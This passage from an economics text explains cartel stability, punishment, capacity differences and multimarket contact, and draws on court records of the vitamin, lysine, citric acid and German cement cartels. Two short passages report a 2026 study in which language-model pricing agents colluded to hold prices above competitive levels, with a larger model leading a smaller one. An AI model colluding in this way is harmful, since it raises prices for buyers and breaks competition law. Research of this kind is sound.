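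The required number can also be lower than full membership. Slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) describe a model of Barrett's in which exactly the required number of countries join. Every country is better off than it would be without the treaty, but the signatories would rather be outsiders. The rule therefore determines how many countries join, but not which ones.

Without commitment, side payments can't hold the full cartel of four together, because it earns 900 and paying every member the 400 it could get outside would take 1,600. If three firms could bind themselves to stay, however, they could pay the fourth 400 to join and share the other 500. Each would get about 167, more than the 133 it earns in a cartel of three. In the journal version of their paper, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) likewise found that payments financed by the members themselves can enlarge a coalition, even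 to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. Carraro (1998), in *The Structure of International Environmental Agreements*, still considered a treaty signed by all countries quite unlikely, even with payments and negotiations that link several issues.

Benefits that only members receive address the problem more directly. In the four-firm example, a benefit worth more than 175 to each member, such as access to a shared patent, would make the full cartel stable. A penalty of the same size on outsiders would have the same effect, provided members were willing to impose it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considered trade restrictions as a way to enforce participation, but warned that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy.

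### Why punishment supports larger groups

A defector faces much heavier punishment under the trigger strategies of the previous section than in the membership models. When a country leaves Barrett's treaty, the others keep cooperating at a reduced level and the leaver continues to benefit, whereas under a trigger strategy one breach ends all cooperation.

The FAO study works out the repeated version for the same kind of treaty. With ten countries, each gets 20,000 under full cooperation and 3,800 without any. A country that cheats while the other nine comply gets 36,200 in that period. Friedman's formula gives a required discount factor of (36,200 − 20,000)/(36,200 − 3,800), or exactly 0.5. This factor is the same for any number of countries. A country in a larger group gains more by cheating, but it also loses more when cooperation ends.

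However, permanent punishment hurts the countries that carry it out. After a breach, all of them would gain by agreeing to start again, and a potential cheat can foresee this. If the threat must survive such renegotiation, group size matters again. In one of the study's examples with very patient countries, at most 67 can sustain full cooperation. A change in costs that cuts the gain from cooperation by more than half raises the limit to 102.

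Repeated interaction can also explain why firms join a cartel that leaves some rivals outside. Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, describe work by Marc Escrihuela-Villar in which firms form the smallest cartel that retaliation can sustain. If any member left, the rest could no longer collude, so the departing firm would not benefit from the high price as an outsider.

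### The umbrella effect and the capacity of outsiders

A cartel's high price lets outsiders charge more and sell more. Economists call this the umbrella effect. Bos and Harrington combined it with the threat of retaliation in a model of firms with different production capacities. Outsiders charge slightly less than the cartel and sell all they can make, while the members supply the remaining demand.

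For example, suppose the original four sellers, with a cost of 4 per unit and a monopoly price of 14, hold together and can make at most 8 units each. Outsiders have the same cost and some capacity of their own.

| Outsiders' capacity, in units | Cartel's best price | Cartel's profit | Outsiders' profit | Discount factor the members need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 13 | 81 | 18 | 0.72 |
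| 10 | 9 | 25 | 50 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

Outside capacity reduces the cartel's profit and makes cheating more tempting. A loyal member uses only part of its capacity, but a cheat can use all of it until the others respond. The four members can make 32 units between them. They sell 10 when there are no outsiders, but only 5 when outsiders can make 10. A loyal member then gives up more sales to keep the agreement, so it must care more about the future to remain loyal.

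Small firms have little reason to join. If an outsider with 2 units of capacity joined, the price would rise from 13 to 14. But under Bos and Harrington's rule that members share sales in proportion to capacity, the firm's profit would fall from 18 to about 6. A larger firm raises the price more by joining and gives up a smaller fraction of its sales. Bos and Harrington therefore expect cartels to consist of the largest firms, and they prove that such a stable cartel exists if firms are patient enough.

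Real cartels usually leave some firms out. Bos and Harrington cite a study of 54 well-known international cartels in which 53 were incomplete. Many were still far larger than the small-coalition results suggest. A European cartel in industrial tubes lasted 13 years with about 75 to 85 per cent of production, although at least two significant producers stayed outside. This evidence fits the models with retaliation better than those in which members only adjust after a departure.

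The umbrella effect also harms people who never buy from the cartel. A company belonging to the Austrian railways sued Kone and other members of a lift and escalator cartel, claiming that the cartel had led it to overpay other suppliers. Austrian law excluded these claims because the outsiders had set their prices independently. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that national law may not exclude such claims altogether. A buyer can recover its loss from the members, even though they earned nothing from the sale, if the cartel was liable to raise outsiders' prices in the circumstances of that market and the members could not have ignored this.

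### What entry costs and speed change

Outsiders' capacity can grow. In the example, a newcomer with 2 units of capacity earns 18 per period while the cartel lasts and nothing once the price falls to cost. At the discount factor of 0.86, which includes a 10 per cent chance per period that the cartel ends, those profits are worth about 126 if sales begin at once, but only about 58 if the plant takes five periods to build. An entry cost of 100 would therefore deter a newcomer that has to wait five periods but not one that can start selling immediately.

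The entrant must also consider how the cartel will respond. Bos and Harrington assume that members ignore outsiders' past actions, but members with idle plants can threaten a price war. That threat is more serious for an entrant with equipment it cannot sell or put to another use. An entrant that can leave cheaply needs the high price to last only long enough to cover its costs.

A cartel can collect high profits for years if new sellers are slow to enter, but the expectation of entry can weaken it before any newcomer arrives. With 5 per cent interest and an immediate response to cheating, the four sellers in the original example can keep colluding if the chance that entry wipes out their profits is no more than about 21 per cent per period. If they know exactly when this will happen, they cannot sustain any collusion in that model. Everyone will undercut in the last period before entry,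 so no one has a reason to hold back in the period before that, and so on back to the present. Entry is not always so destructive. Chinese vitamin C makers and American shale oil producers, for example, added supply that an existing group had to accommodate or fight.

A firm is tempted to stay outside a group only if it can share the group's gains without restraining itself, and if the other members would carry on without it. New entrants threaten the group only if they can supply what it withholds soon enough to matter to its members, and can recover the cost of doing so.

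## Unequal members, changing strength and contact in many markets

Differences in cost, capacity and patience affect both what each member of a cartel will accept and how well the others can punish it.

Suppose one of the four sellers in the running example has a cost of 8 per unit instead of 4. It would prefer a monopoly price of 16, while the others would prefer 14. The group would earn most if only the three lower-cost sellers produced, but the fourth would agree to this only if they paid it. Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2015), in *The discontent cartel member and cartel collapse*, note that high-cost firms tend to want larger price increases, but they consider disagreement over how to divide the market far more common than disagreement over price.

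Differences in patience also affect how the profit must be divided. A price-setting seller keeps to the agreement if its share of the group's profit is at least 1 minus its discount factor. If three sellers have a discount factor of 0.8 and the fourth has 0.6, the three patient sellers each need 20% of the profit and the impatient one needs 40%. Those shares add up to exactly 100%, so the agreement can hold, but not with an equal split. The least patient member therefore gets the most, and since nobody can observe patience directly, every member has a reason to pretend to be impatient.

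If the members do not adjust the shares, unequal patience weakens the cartel. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derived this result for two sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, then tested it with language models that set prices. Two models instructed to value long-run profit kept prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one of the two was instructed to value only immediate profit, the figure was 10 per cent.

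### When the largest member is hard to punish

Compte, Jenny and Rey (2002), in *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, studied firms with equal costs but different capacities. Suppose there are 100 buyers, each willing to pay up to 1 for a single unit, and three firms that produce at no cost up to their capacity. The members divide sales in proportion to usable capacity, which is the division that requires the least patience. Usable capacity is capped at 100 because a firm cannot sell to more buyers than there are.

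| Capacities of the three firms | What the two smaller firms can supply together | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 80 | 0.33 |
| 80, 20, 20 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 200, 50, 50 | 100 | 0.50 |

If three firms with capacities of 40 each share 100 buyers, each firm sells 33.3 units under the agreement, or 40 if it cheats. In the price war that follows, the cheater's rivals can serve only 80 buyers, so it can always sell to the remaining 20 at full price. The cheater gains 6.7 once and loses 13.3 in every later period.

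With capacities of 80, 20 and 20, the large firm sells 66.7 units under the agreement and 80 if it cheats. Its rivals can take only 40 buyers from it, so it can still sell 60 units at full price. Cheating therefore gains it 13.3 units at first and then loses it only 6.7 per period compared with the agreement, so the cartel needs twice the discount factor.

The small firms are also hard to punish, because the large firm will not cut its price very far. It can earn 60 by serving the leftover buyers, so it has no reason to sell its 80 units for less than 0.75 each. A small firm that has cheated can sell all 20 of its units at just under 0.75 and earn about 15, not much less than the 16.7 it had under the agreement.

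The effect of inequality reverses when firms have a lot of spare capacity. With capacities of 200, 50 and 50, the two small firms can together serve the whole market, so they can drive the large firm's profit to zero. The large firm's second 100 units don't help it, even when it cheats, and the small firms gain less from cheating than they could if they each had 100.

Compte and colleagues applied their analysis to Nestlé's 1992 takeover of Perrier, a rival in French bottled water. They estimated that Perrier could supply the whole French market, while Nestlé and BSN, the third large producer, could each supply about a third. Their formula gives a required discount factor of about 0.60 before the merger and 0.75 after it, because the only remaining rival would have been too small to punish the merged firm. Nestlé had agreed to transfer Volvic, one of Perrier's main springs, to BSN, which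 would have made the two firms more equal. If each could then have served the whole market, the required discount factor would have fallen to 0.5. A remedy meant to prevent one firm from dominating can therefore make collusion easier. The European Commission was also worried about two evenly matched firms, and approved the takeover only after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and three billion litres of capacity to a third party.

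### When the smallest member has too little to lose

Vasconcelos (2005), in *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, also concluded that inequality hinders collusion, but the main obstacle in his model is the least efficient member. Firms choose quantities, and each owns part of an asset that lowers its costs. A firm with little of the asset has high costs and a small share of the cartel's sales.

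In the running example, a member with a small quota gains more by cheating than one with a large quota. Suppose the cartel sells 10 units at a price of 14, each costing 4 to make, and one member's quota is 5 units while another's is 1. If the large member cheats, its best option is to sell 7.5 units, which raises its profit only from 50 to about 56 because the extra sales lower the price on the 5 units it already sells. The small member would sell 5.5 units and triple its profit, from 10 to about 30, because the lower price mostly reduces what the other members earn. Higher costs make it more expensive for a small firm to expand, which reduces the temptation, but in Vasconcelos's model small firms are still more tempted to cheat than large ones.

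The large member also has the most to lose from a price war. If the members flood the market until the price falls to cost, the large member loses 50 per period and the small one loses 10. The firm whose participation matters most therefore has the strongest reason not to take part.

The two models make different predictions about which firms are tempted to cheat because they limit small firms in different ways. In Compte and colleagues' model, a small firm cannot exceed its capacity, so it cannot take many customers from its rivals or do much damage in a price war. In Vasconcelos's model, a small firm can expand at a cost, so its small share gives it a lot to gain from cheating and little to lose. Predicting which member of a real cartel will cheat would therefore require knowing how quickly its small members can grow.

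*Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (2018) examines cartels whose members sell products of different quality and keep the market shares they had before the cartel. In such a cartel, the member most inclined to cheat is the one with the lowest mark-up over cost under competition, regardless of its size.

### How inequality can supply a leader

Somebody has to organise a cartel, and the work may be hard to divide. Suppose one of the four price-setting sellers must spend 30 per period on running the cartel. With equal shares of 25, no member would do it. A member with a share of 50 would still keep 20, and the other three would get about 17 each, which is enough to keep them in the cartel if their discount factor is at least 0.83. If the organiser took 70, the others would get only 10 each and would need a discount factor of at least 0.9.

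On this basis, Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos found in *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures* (2012) that a medium degree of inequality is best for collusion. The leader must be large enough to bear the cost, but not so large that the small members would rather cheat. An efficient member can also act as a swing producer, changing its own output to hold the price when others do not. Levenstein and Suslow cite Mukesh Eswaran's argument that such a member can cut its output in a recession to save weaker members from bankruptcy. This keeps the cartel together and gives the weaker members a reason to keep to the agreement in the next boom.

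*Asymmetric Cartels* (Ganslandt et al.) points out that many convicted cartels had a leader much larger than its rivals. This supports the paper's theory less than it might seem to, because convicted cartels are an unusual sample. *Explicit vs Tacit Collusion* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) argues that a few equal firms can often collude without an agreement, so they have little reason to risk the penalties for forming a cartel. Unequal firms find it harder to monitor one another and gain more from meeting. If this is right, court records will contain many unequal cartels even though inequality may make collusion harder.

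Keppo and colleagues also found a leader when they paired a larger language model with a smaller one. The larger model settled on a high price and the smaller one followed. Prices rose to about 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost the same as with two identical models, but took much longer to reach that level.

### When a member outgrows its share

Cartels often avoid arguments over market shares by allocating them according to past sales. The organic peroxides cartel, for example, based its 1971 quotas on each firm's sales in 1969 and 1970. Such a rule is easy to accept at the start, but it freezes the members' relative positions.

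Suppose the original four sellers can each make 8 units and sell 2.5 under the agreement. As in the previous section, they need a discount factor of 0.69. If one of them expands its capacity to 10 units, it could cheat by supplying the entire market, so it needs a discount factor of 0.75 to accept its old share. If the members instead divide the profit in proportion to capacity, the expanded firm gets about 29, the others get about 24 each, and they all need a discount factor of 0.71. Members with a discount factor of 0.72 could therefore continue the agreement only if they changed the shares.

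The other members may still refuse to give up profit to a member that has just made itself more dangerous by expanding. Rewarding it would encourage everyone to build more plants, and the growing member cannot easily commit not to expand again and demand more. Alliances have a similar problem with rising powers, where a bargain fails because a party cannot commit to keeping it once its position has improved.

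Sewon, the fourth-largest member of the lysine cartel, had a quota of 33,500 tons in 1992, or 13.4 per cent of the market. The others raised its quota to 37,000 tons for 1994 and offered 39,000 for 1995, but Sewon was building a new plant and wanted 50,000. When the talks failed, it said it would still cooperate on price but not on quantity. In the choline chloride cartel, Chinook demanded a larger share after opening a factory in Singapore, and stopped attending meetings when the European members refused. The United Arab Emirates also disputed its OPEC quota after expanding its capacity.

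Harrington and colleagues asked why a firm that is unhappy with its share would join a cartel, and why the others would let it in. In their model, the firm hopes that the market will grow, and the others do not know how much spare capacity it has. In one of their examples, four firms each get a quarter of the sales and have a discount factor of 0.7. The group earns 100 per period, so each member earns 25 per period, which is worth about 83 in total after discounting. A firm that can serve 60 per cent of the market would earn 60 by cheating, so it stays loyal, but a firm that can serve 90 per cent would earn 90, so it cheats. If demand grows by 25 per cent, a loyal member's share is worth about 104, and even the larger firm stays loyal.

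Before anyone knows whether demand will grow, the large firm is willing to wait if the chance of growth is at least about 20 per cent. The other three accept the risk if they think there is at least a 71 per cent chance that the large firm has the smaller of its possible capacities. If demand then fails to grow, the large firm undercuts everyone and the cartel collapses. Harrington and colleagues present the model only as proof that a cartel can collapse this way even when every firm calculates correctly.

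### The German cement cartel

From at least 1991, Germany's six largest cement producers ran four regional cartels. They based most quotas on past sales. In the east, where they had just bought state-owned plants, they used each plant's share of capacity under the former communist government. Every member reported its production to the trade association so the others could check that it had kept to its quota.

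One of the six, Readymix, expected the reconstruction of eastern Germany to create a boom. It invested heavily in a plant at Rüdersdorf, near Berlin, and by 1999 the plant accounted for 40 per cent of the company's German capacity. Its quota did not grow to match. Dyckerhoff, another member, calculated that Readymix concealed about 4 million of the 10.4 million tons that Rüdersdorf produced between 1993 and 1997. Readymix put the excess at 2.9 million.

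This was the kind of secret cheating Stigler described, on a huge scale, but it did not end the cartel. The other members found out, and Readymix compensated at least two of them. It gave one, Schwenk, 70,500 tons of its annual quota from 1999 to 2001. A court later found that Readymix had "choked back its anger" and returned to its agreed quantities to avoid open competition, even though this left Rüdersdorf underused.

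Demand then collapsed, from about 65,000 new buildings in eastern Germany in 1997 to only 34,000 in 2002. In November 2001, Readymix announced that it would start supplying its own concrete factories in southern Germany, which had been buying from other cartel members, and it did so in February 2002. The other members did not cut prices when they heard the announcement, which suggests that they did not yet expect the cartel to end.

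Readymix went further and sharply cut its published prices, which every customer and rival could see. Cement buyers normally negotiated discounts of more than a quarter off the list price, so a firm that wanted to cheat quietly could have offered bigger discounts. Readymix's average list price in 2002 was about 45 euros per ton, well below the 63 euros that the other members' customers had paid after discounts the year before. The rivals left their list prices mostly unchanged and responded with discounts. In 2003, after adjustment for costs and demand, their customers were paying about 27 euros per ton less than in the mid-1990s, while Readymix's were paying only about 13 euros less. One of the members had meanwhile confessed to the German competition authority in return for amnesty.

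The price data come from 36 customers and cover about 4 per cent of German cement sales. They cannot show whether Readymix won any market share, and Harrington and colleagues use them to describe the collapse, not to test whether discontent caused it. The claim that it did rests on the court's findings and the order of events, which suggest that members could repair the damage from cheating as long as Readymix thought the cartel was still worth having. A large new plant and a shrinking market together changed Readymix's view.

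### Contact in several markets

Rivals often meet in more than one market. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, showed that this does not necessarily help them collude. A firm that expects to be punished in every market for cheating in one will, if it decides to cheat, cheat in all of them. If the firms and the markets are identical, and costs per unit do not change with output, contact in two markets doubles both the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment, so collusion is no easier to sustain.

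Contact in many markets helps a cartel when the threat of punishment in one market is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose two equal firms meet in markets A and B. Each market yields a monopoly profit of 1 per period, which the firms split, and their discount factor is 0.75. They detect a price cut after one period in market A and after three periods in market B.

Colluding is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.75), or 2, to each firm in each market. A firm that cheats in market A gets 1 and then nothing, so collusion holds there. A firm that cheats in market B gets 1 for three periods, which is worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625, or about 2.31. That is more than 2, so collusion in market B fails if the firms treat the markets separately.

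Now suppose the firms agree that cheating in either market will end collusion in both. The best a cheat can do is to start in market B, where its rival will not notice for three periods, and behave well in market A until the last of them:

| Period | Profit in market A | Profit in market B | Weight | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
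| 4 onwards | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The total is 3.75, which is less than the 4 that loyalty in both markets is worth, so the firms can now collude in both. The spare deterrence in market A makes up for the shortfall in market B.

The spare deterrence is not always enough to sustain collusion in both markets. By the same calculation, joint punishment lowers the discount factor that market B requires from about 0.79 to 0.73. Firms with a discount factor of 0.7 could collude in market A alone, but if they tied it to market B, collusion would fail in both. If both markets had a detection lag of three periods, joint punishment would not help, because a firm would earn about 4.6 across the two by cheating and 4 by staying loyal.

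Later work identified other ways contact can matter. Managers may dislike large swings in profit, for example because of how they are paid. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, pointed out that a firm's decision in one market then depends on how it is doing in the others. Cheating everywhere brings a windfall followed by a slump, which such managers would rather avoid, so contact can support collusion even when the markets are identical. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, modelled firms that collude by staying out of each other's territory, because entering it would invite entry in return.

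### Evidence from airlines

Airlines are a good test of the theory because the same few carriers compete on many routes, and the overlap varies from pair to pair. In 1994, William Evans and Ioannis Kessides published a study of fares on the 1,000 largest American routes. After allowing for lasting differences between routes, they found that fares were higher where the competing carriers also met often on other routes.

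Ciliberto and Williams (2014), in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, tried to measure how much airlines cooperate. They found that two airlines with more routes in common charged more similar fares and changed them less often. They then estimated how much weight each airline gives to its rivals' profits when it sets a fare, letting that weight vary with contact. Airlines with little contact did not cooperate at all, while those that met on many routes coordinated almost perfectly. More contact made a difference only when existing contact was low or moderate, as one would expect if airlines cannot raise fares beyond the level that is best for them jointly.

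Neither study contains direct evidence of a threat or a punishment. Carriers choose which routes to fly, and whatever leads two of them to the same routes, such as similar costs or neighbouring hubs, may also affect their fares. Even if contact causes higher fares, the fare data cannot show whether the reason is fear of retaliation on other routes or better knowledge of a familiar rival, or whether any collusion is tacit or arranged in secret talks. The studies also cannot show that carriers use a stronger threat of retaliation than they need on one route to sustain high fares on another where the threat would otherwise be too weak, which is the mechanism in Bernheim and Whinston's theory.

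Inequality weakens a group if members cannot adjust their shares to fit their differences, or if the loyal members are too weak or too reluctant to punish a cheat. A member that grows stronger threatens the group when its gain from acting alone rises faster than the share the others will give it. Dealing with each other in several areas helps only if members have more deterrence than they need in one area and will use it to punish a breach in another.

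## Court and regulatory records: how the vitamin, lysine and citric acid cartels were run

In the 1990s, manufacturers of vitamins, lysine and citric acid ran price-fixing cartels across much of the world. Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed, and citric acid goes into soft drinks, processed food and detergents. Investigators later obtained the members' minutes, sales tables and price lists, and an executive at one lysine producer secretly recorded meetings for the FBI.

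| Cartel | Members | Period | Main fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | Roche, BASF, Rhône-Poulenc and ten others | 1989–1999 | US: Roche $500m, BASF $225m, three Japanese firms $137m. EU: €855m |
| Lysine | Ajinomoto, Kyowa Hakko, Sewon, Cheil, Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) | 1990–1995 | US: ADM $70m. EU: €110m, later €103m |
| Citric acid | ADM, Roche, Haarmann & Reimer, Jungbunzlauer, Cerestar | 1991–1995 | US: Haarmann & Reimer $50m, ADM $30m. EU: €135m |

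The European vitamin fine was a record (DW, *Record Fines for Vitamin Cartels*, 2001), but a court later cut two companies' shares of it sharply (Halliday, *Cartel fines slashed for BASF, Daiichi*, 2006). The lysine fines fell slightly on appeal (Times Higher Education, *Commission welcomes judgment of the Court of Justice*, 2006). ADM's European lysine fine was originally €47.3 million (Agence Europe, *Fines on members of lysine cartel are reduced*), which was more than its European lysine sales for all of 1995, about €41 million (the Commission's lysine decision, reproduced by Lexaris).

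### Dividing the market

Vitamin prices fell in the late 1980s as the producers competed. In September 1989, executives of Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc met for two days in Zurich to stop the prices of vitamins A and E from falling, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003). On the first day, the marketing heads estimated the size of the market and divided it by each firm's 1988 sales. On the second day, the division heads approved the shares and assured one another they would respect them. BASF wanted more than its 30 per cent and Rhône-Poulenc more than its 15, but both settled for roughly what they had. Most of the later vitamin cartels used the same method, with 1990 as the base year.

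Every year the marketing heads forecast demand and converted each firm's percentage share into tonnages for the world, each region and each country. They called the result the budget, and the Commission remarks that the system closely resembled a single company's internal financial controls. Under the vitamin A budget for western Europe in 1998, Roche got 44.3 per cent, BASF 32.1 and Rhône-Poulenc 23.6. The firms usually raised prices by 5 per cent at a time, starting on 1 April. One firm, normally Roche, announced the increase and the others followed, so that they could claim to be following the market leader if anyone complained.

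Eisai, a Japanese producer of vitamin E, at first stayed outside the cartel and sold more than the others had expected, and prices barely rose in 1990. It joined in January 1991, when the Europeans raised its quota from 10 to 11 per cent. A fire had just badly damaged Rhône-Poulenc's vitamin E plant. Roche and BASF supplied the company with vitamin E until the plant reopened, rather than taking its customers.

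Members could also agree in advance that market shares would change. BASF had expanded its beta-carotene plant and doubled its share to 21 per cent. In 1992 Roche, the only other producer, agreed that BASF could gain another percentage point a year until it reached 30 per cent. Sewon's demand for a larger lysine quota was harder to settle, because four other members would have had to accept smaller shares.

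The lysine producers first tried to agree on prices without agreeing on market shares. The Asian producers had been colluding since at least 1990 or 1991, according to the allegations summarised by the Court of First Instance, the EU court that heard ADM's first appeal. ADM started selling lysine in 1991, with a plant designed to be the largest in the world, and American prices roughly halved. ADM joined the cartel in June 1992, and prices recovered. But ADM wanted a share that reflected its new capacity, while Ajinomoto, the established leader, wanted to stay ahead. Without agreed volumes, each firm kept trying to protect its sales, and prices fell again in 1993.

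At a meeting in Irvine, California, in October 1993, ADM's vice-chairman, Michael Andreas, threatened to flood the market unless the producers agreed on volumes, according to the American appeals court that upheld the convictions of two ADM executives in 2000. The producers agreed soon afterwards. Mark Whitacre, the head of ADM's lysine business, had been working with the FBI since late 1992 and recorded the negotiations.

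ADM's target for 1994 was 67,000 tons. Harrington and Skrzypacz quote a recording from that March in which another ADM executive, Terrance Wilson, told the other members that if ADM could be sure of its tonnage, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." Once the members had fixed their tonnages, a member that cut its price was not allowed to keep any extra sales it won. The European Commission likewise concluded that the vitamin C and B5 producers regarded their quotas as minimum sales and considered the agreement intact as long as every member met its quota.

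### Reporting sales and catching false reports

The vitamin A and E producers monitored one another through four levels of management. Regional managers spoke by telephone weekly and exchanged sales figures for each country monthly. Global product managers met quarterly to compare sales with the budget. Marketing heads met two or three times a year to settle prices and the next budget, and division heads met to resolve disputes and show their support for the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow observe that successful cartels often separate policy from routine monitoring in this way.

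Eisai sent its figures only to Roche, which sent back the combined sales of the three European producers. Eisai could therefore check its own market share but not whether one European producer was cheating another. Several other Japanese producers also preferred to meet Roche alone, so much of the information in the vitamin cartels passed through Roche.

The citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports, as Harrington and Skrzypacz note, citing the economist John Connor. Lysine cartel members sent their monthly figures to Ajinomoto and, in Harrington and Skrzypacz's view, acted as if the reports were accurate.

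The vitamin B2 producers had good reason to doubt one another's reports. Takeda, a Japanese member, had agreed to sell at most 420 tonnes. At a meeting in March 1995, the others pointed out that official statistics showed about 500 tonnes of exports from Japan and that Takeda sold about 80 more at home, for a total of 580. Takeda's representatives declined to discuss quantities because, according to their own memorandum, they did not want to spoil their cooperative stance on raising the price of vitamin C, the main subject of the meeting. Roche said it already knew Takeda was understating its sales by up to 20 per cent.

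Roche and BASF could catch Takeda because its sales crossed a border and customs officials counted them. But Takeda said it could not reduce its sales, though it assured Roche that it had not expanded its plant. The B2 cartel ended about six months after the confrontation.

### Correcting the shares

A vitamin A producer that sold more than its share during the year had to slow its sales until the others caught up. If it was still well ahead in December, it had to buy vitamins from the members that had fallen behind. Such a purchase, made at or near the cartel's price, transfers the profit on the excess sales to the firms that lost them. The lysine and citric acid producers had similar arrangements. Trade between rivals can also look like ordinary business, although Levenstein and Suslow warn that compensation may make the authorities more likely to notice a cartel.

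The producers also used these purchases when shares shifted without anyone cheating. In 1994, demand grew rapidly for vitamin E in products for people, which Rhône-Poulenc did not supply. To keep its 16 per cent of the whole market, it would have had to sell much more vitamin E for animal feed at the others' expense. The other producers allowed it up to 21 per cent of the feed market and agreed to buy enough from it to cover any remaining shortfall. Roche made such purchases in 1996, and both Roche and BASF did in 1997.

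The cartels often did not punish members for slightly exceeding their quotas. ADM sold 68,334 tons of lysine against its target of 67,000, about 2 per cent too much, and Whitacre told the others that this was "almost on target." The vitamin B5 cartel, which lasted eight years, had no formal compensation scheme. Daiichi, the third member, said that Roche complained when it exceeded its quota but in practice tolerated differences of up to 2 per cent.

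Members mostly used price wars as a threat when negotiations stalled. A BASF executive wrote next to Takeda's proposed vitamin B2 quota, "If they go higher war?" In August 1993, the three European vitamin C producers told Takeda they would abandon the agreement unless it cut its sales, and by BASF's account Takeda gave in. Andreas's threat in Irvine also concerned the terms of a future agreement.

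In all three industries, members fixed shares, exchanged figures, checked them where they could, corrected the differences, and kept the option of a price war. The Commission mentions no price war among the vitamin A and E producers in nine and a half years. In Green and Porter's theory, members fight because they cannot tell a rival's extra output from weak demand. The Commission's account is consistent with this, because these companies devoted a great deal of management time to making sure they could tell the two apart.

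### Why some vitamin cartels outlasted others

Roche took part in every vitamin cartel, and the cartels used much the same methods, yet some lasted nearly three times as long as others. The prices below are European prices per kilogram, in euros or in ecus, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

| Vitamin | Members | Period | Price near the start | Price at or near the peak | Later price | What preceded the end |
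|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Roche, BASF, Rhône-Poulenc | 1989–1999 | 38.80 | 54.50 | – | American investigation |
| E | The same three and Eisai | 1989–1999 | 18.60 | 31.10 | – | American investigation |
| B5 | Roche, BASF, Daiichi | 1991–1999 | 12 | 20 | – | American investigation |
| C | Roche, Takeda, Merck, BASF | 1991–1995 | 11.50 | 15 | 7.50 | Chinese entry and a dispute over cuts |
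| B2 | Roche, BASF, Takeda | 1991–1995 | 43 | 56 | 40 | ADM's entry and hidden sales |
| B1 | Roche, Takeda, BASF | 1991–1994 | 32.50 | 38 | 16 | Chinese entry |
| B6 | Roche, Takeda, Daiichi | 1991–1994 | 25 | 46.50 | 20 | Chinese entry and a member's price cuts |

The cartels in vitamins A, B2, B5 and B6 all had three members, so the number of members does not explain the difference. Outside supply explains more of it. The only significant outsider in vitamin A was a Russian company with 7 to 9 per cent of the market. In vitamin E, Chinese producers took about a decade to increase their share from less than 1 per cent to 7 per cent. In vitamin B6, their share rose from 3 per cent in 1989 to about 48 per cent in 1993, by Roche's estimate, before falling to 16 per cent in 1997.

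The cartels' members could ignore an entrant, match its price or buy its output. In 1992 the vitamin B1 producers debated whether to ignore entrants or buy their output. In 1993 they decided to match Chinese prices for important customers who bought the cheaper feed grade, hoping to keep prices high for everyone else. By mid-1994 they considered the agreement no longer viable.

The vitamin B2 cartel bought up an entrant's output, which worked for a while. In 1993, the members discovered that Coors, an American producer, had more capacity than they had thought. Roche agreed to buy 115 tonnes, half of what Coors could make, and BASF took 43 tonnes of this from Roche to match their 62:38 quota ratio. But Coors later sold the plant to ADM, whose share of the European market rose from 2 to 9 per cent, mostly at Roche's expense. BASF saw no point in raising prices further, because this would only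 make ADM's entry easier.

In the vitamin C cartel, the entry of Chinese producers led to a quarrel over who should cut back. The four members subtracted outsiders' expected sales from total demand and divided the rest. Roche got 52 per cent, Takeda 30, Merck 10 and BASF 8. As Chinese sales grew, there was less to divide. In 1992 Takeda sold 104 per cent of its quota, while Merck sold less than 86 per cent and BASF less than 89. Takeda argued that firms that could not sell their quotas should have smaller ones. Roche replied that BASF and Merck would then stop cooperating and start cutting prices.

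The other members wanted everyone to cut their 1993 vitamin C quotas by 5 per cent. Takeda at first accepted only 2.2 per cent, and agreed to deeper cuts after the ultimatum that August. In 1994 Takeda proposed that the members jointly buy Chinese vitamin C to take it off the market. The others refused because this would have reopened the question of market shares. The quotas were based on past sales, so they did not adjust when Chinese producers took business from some members and not from others.

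It is less clear that Chinese entry alone ended the vitamin C cartel. Its last known meeting was in August 1995, two months after the FBI raided ADM over lysine. Investigators were also looking into citric acid and had asked Roche's American subsidiary for documents. At the August meeting, the members agreed on strict secrecy. Roche claims it had already announced the end of the agreement by then. But according to Takeda's notes, the members were still setting quotas and a minimum price of about 24 marks per kilogram. BASF later claimed the price had already fallen to 15 marks.

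The collapse of one vitamin cartel did not bring down the rest. Roche and Takeda ended their agreements on B1, B6 and folic acid around June 1994 but went on colluding in B2 and C. Under the theory of multimarket contact, a firm that cheats in one market may be punished in all of them, but these three agreements ended mostly because new producers entered, which was no member's fault. Takeda's cheating in B2 is a better test. The B2 and vitamin C cartels ended within about a month of each other, but the Commission found no evidence that the end of one caused the end of the other.

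Citric acid producers also lost customers to Chinese exporters when they raised prices, and agreed to win selected customers back by undercutting the Chinese. Chinese producers have since become important in lysine too. In January 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/74* imposed a provisional anti-dumping duty on Chinese lysine, which raises the cost of the Chinese imports that other lysine producers compete with in Europe.

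### Cheating in the Sugar Institute

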